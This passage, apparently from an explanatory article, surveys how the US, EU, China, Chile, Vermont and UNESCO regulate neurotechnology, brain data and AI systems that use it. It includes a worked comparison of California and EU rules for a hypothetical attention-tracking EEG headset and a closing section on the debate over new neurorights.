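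Software that keeps learning fits poorly into this system because the FDA approves a particular version. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a plan that lists future changes and how they will test each one. A stimulation controller could then update itself, but only in ways the plan describes. Makers of internet-connected devices must also show how they will find and fix security flaws, which is part of what Schroder and colleagues want from regulators. Approval doesn't oblige a company to keep supporting an implant after the company runs out of money.

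The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against low-risk products sold only with general wellness claims, which usually includes headsets for relaxation or focus. It doesn't extend this exemption to stimulators, and its guidance has given a neurostimulator sold to improve memory as an example of a product that is too risky. The EU is stricter about stimulators. Its medical-device law covers equipment that uses currents or magnetic fields to change brain activity through the skull, even if the equipment has no medical purpose, and in 2022 the European Commission put such equipment in the highest risk class. The law doesn't cover headsets that only record brain activity and are sold without medical claims.

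China approved Neuracle's implant under its own medical-device rules. In February 2024, a national committee also published ethics guidelines for BCI research through the science ministry. Researchers should obtain ethics approval and informed consent under these guidelines, and give priority to restoring lost abilities. The guidelines allow some work on enhancement, such as changing attention or sleep, if it is strictly regulated and clearly beneficial. They also advise against replacing or weakening human decision-making until a BCI demonstrably exceeds human ability and society accepts its use. This advice is relevant to the AI copilots that help steer robotic arms, though a copilot that only helps carry out a user's choice might comply. The guidelines have no penalties of their own, so enforcement depends on ethics committees and on China's binding laws about research and personal data.

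### AI systems

Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, points out that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect neural data but don't regulate the AI that uses it (Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025)). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, binds the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them.

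The Act bans some forms of manipulation, but only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. These appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

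The law firm Wiggin gives one example of an imperceptible technique, images hidden so that people don't notice them but their brains may still process them. The Act's preamble warns that brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe a game headset that secretly trains a player's brain to reveal information such as bank details, which resembles Martinovic and colleagues' experiment with a consumer headset. The ban would not cover ordinary brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, because the preamble exempts lawful medical treatment.

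The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data (physical, physiological or behavioural measurements), except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are legal but classed as high-risk, and the organisation using one must tell the people it analyses. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions, so a fatigue-detecting headband for miners could stay legal in Europe as well as in California. Attention is harder to classify, but the Commission's guidelines treat the ban as covering schools that use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention.

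These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a violation can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that some uses of a high-risk system may still be prohibited.

AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs assessment by an independent body, as brain implants do. The manufacturer will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For a closed-loop stimulator, these requirements would make some safeguards against harmful adjustments legally binding. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for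 other high-risk uses such as emotion recognition. The EU's existing medical-device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

### Fundamental rights

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change, then tested it in court against the US company Emotiv. He had used its EEG headset, the Insight, and Emotiv had stored his recordings on its servers. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

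*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) reports that in August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase Girardi's data. The court held that research on the data required his specific consent, and that accepting general terms was not enough. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 Chile's health authority concluded that the headset was not an ordinary medical device. The ruling protected Girardi's recordings but did not bring similar headsets under medical regulation. A general data-protection law, modelled largely on the GDPR, takes effect in Chile on 1 December 2026.

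Vermont also has a list of neurological rights, but it lacks Chile's means of enforcing them. *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. Cooley notes that legislators removed all the bill's binding rules for companies before passing it. They asked an advisory council to recommend further protections by January 2027.

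UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology in November 2025. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers products from design to disposal and, according to Inside Privacy, is addressed to research organisations and companies as well as governments. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and against monitoring employees' productivity. A UNESCO brochure says it covers both neural data and other data that can reveal mental states. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, and the United States, where many neurotechnology companies are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. The Recommendation will probably mainly affect countries that are still writing their laws.

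### An attention headset in California and the EU

Suppose a large company sells an EEG headset to adults for use with a news app. Software turns the brain signals into an attention score from 0 to 100, and when the score falls, an AI system changes what appears next. The company makes no medical claims. These are the main rules in each place:

| What the company does | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
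| Records EEG | Must give notice, but needs no consent in advance | Needs a legal basis, usually consent; explicit consent if the recordings are health data |
| Calculates attention | Stricter rules apply if this counts as inferring a characteristic | The score is personal data; AI rules depend on whether attention counts as an emotion |
| Adapts the news | User can't opt out of this use, because it is the service they requested | Legal unless it meets all the conditions of the manipulation ban |
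| Sells the data to advertisers | Allowed until the user opts out | Needs a legal basis, in practice consent |
| Supplies headsets to an employer to monitor staff | Employer may not use them from January 2027, except for safety | Banned if this is emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons |

In both places, users can ask to see their data and have it deleted. If attention counts as an emotion, the EU company must also already tell users about the inference, and it must meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. If the company advertised the headset as a treatment for attention deficit disorder, it would need to follow medical-device rules in both places.

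These rules mostly don't cover the app's effect on its user. An AI system that learns which stories hold a particular person's attention might keep her reading for an extra 20 minutes a day, or about 120 hours a year, though no single session does much damage. To use the EU's manipulation ban, a regulator would have to show that the technique was manipulative or imperceptible and that the lost time amounted to significant harm. California's neural-data law regulates the information, not what the AI does with the user's attention.

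The company could also avoid California's neural-data rules by replacing the EEG sensors with a webcam. Software could estimate her attention from her gaze and facial expression, perhaps more accurately, but the estimate would be inferred from nonneural information. It would still be personal information, so she would keep the ordinary rights to access and delete it. In the EU the switch would make less difference, because the AI Act's emotion rules cover faces as well as brain signals.

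### Do people need new neurorights?

Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who helped inspire Chile's amendment, and his colleagues have proposed five neurorights: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from bias. Supporters argue that ordinary privacy law assumes people know what they are disclosing. People who share an EEG recording can't see what is in it, as they could with a photograph. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked in Route Fifty what a company might be able to read from today's data in five years. Her concern is reasonable, given what Kunz and colleagues found about inner speech.

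The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued against the proposal in *Novel Neurorights* (2022). He thought advocates were adding human rights without good reason and treating the brain as more exceptional than it is. International law already protects freedom of thought and privacy, and courts can apply these rights to new technology. Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) also published a critical study of Chile's amendment, its proposed neurorights law and the Emotiv ruling.

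The Emotiv case doesn't settle the dispute. After the amendment, Girardi won the deletion of his recordings and a finding that the company needed proper consent, but a European customer could have asked for both under the GDPR, which doesn't mention the brain. The amendment probably mattered more in Chile than it would have in the EU because Chile's data-protection law was weak and dated from 1999. New rights could help in other countries with weak privacy laws while adding little in the EU. Rights to mental integrity or personal identity might add more where AI stimulates the brain, since a privacy law can't do much about a device that changes someone's mood without storing any data.

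Other critics accept that people need more protection but think neural data is the wrong thing to regulate. Victory points out that heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech can together reveal a person's emotions at least as well as some brain recordings, and browsing history can also provide clues to their thoughts. A law limited to brain data would leave out these sources, while one that covered all nervous system activity could include computer mouse movements. In *Beyond Neural Data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany proposed protecting "cognitive biometrics", meaning any biometric data that can reveal mental states. UNESCO's Recommendation is similarly broad, and the MIND Act would have the FTC study related biometric and behavioural data too.

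Regulating inferences is also difficult because many ordinary products make them. A music app that suggests sad songs after a late-night search is inferring its user's mood. Rules about particular uses, such as California's ban on inferring employees' emotions, avoid most of this problem because they apply whether the employer uses a headset or a camera. But they don't protect stored recordings from uses nobody has thought of yet. Vermont's law would limit such uses without requiring a court to decide whether the brain deserves its own rights.
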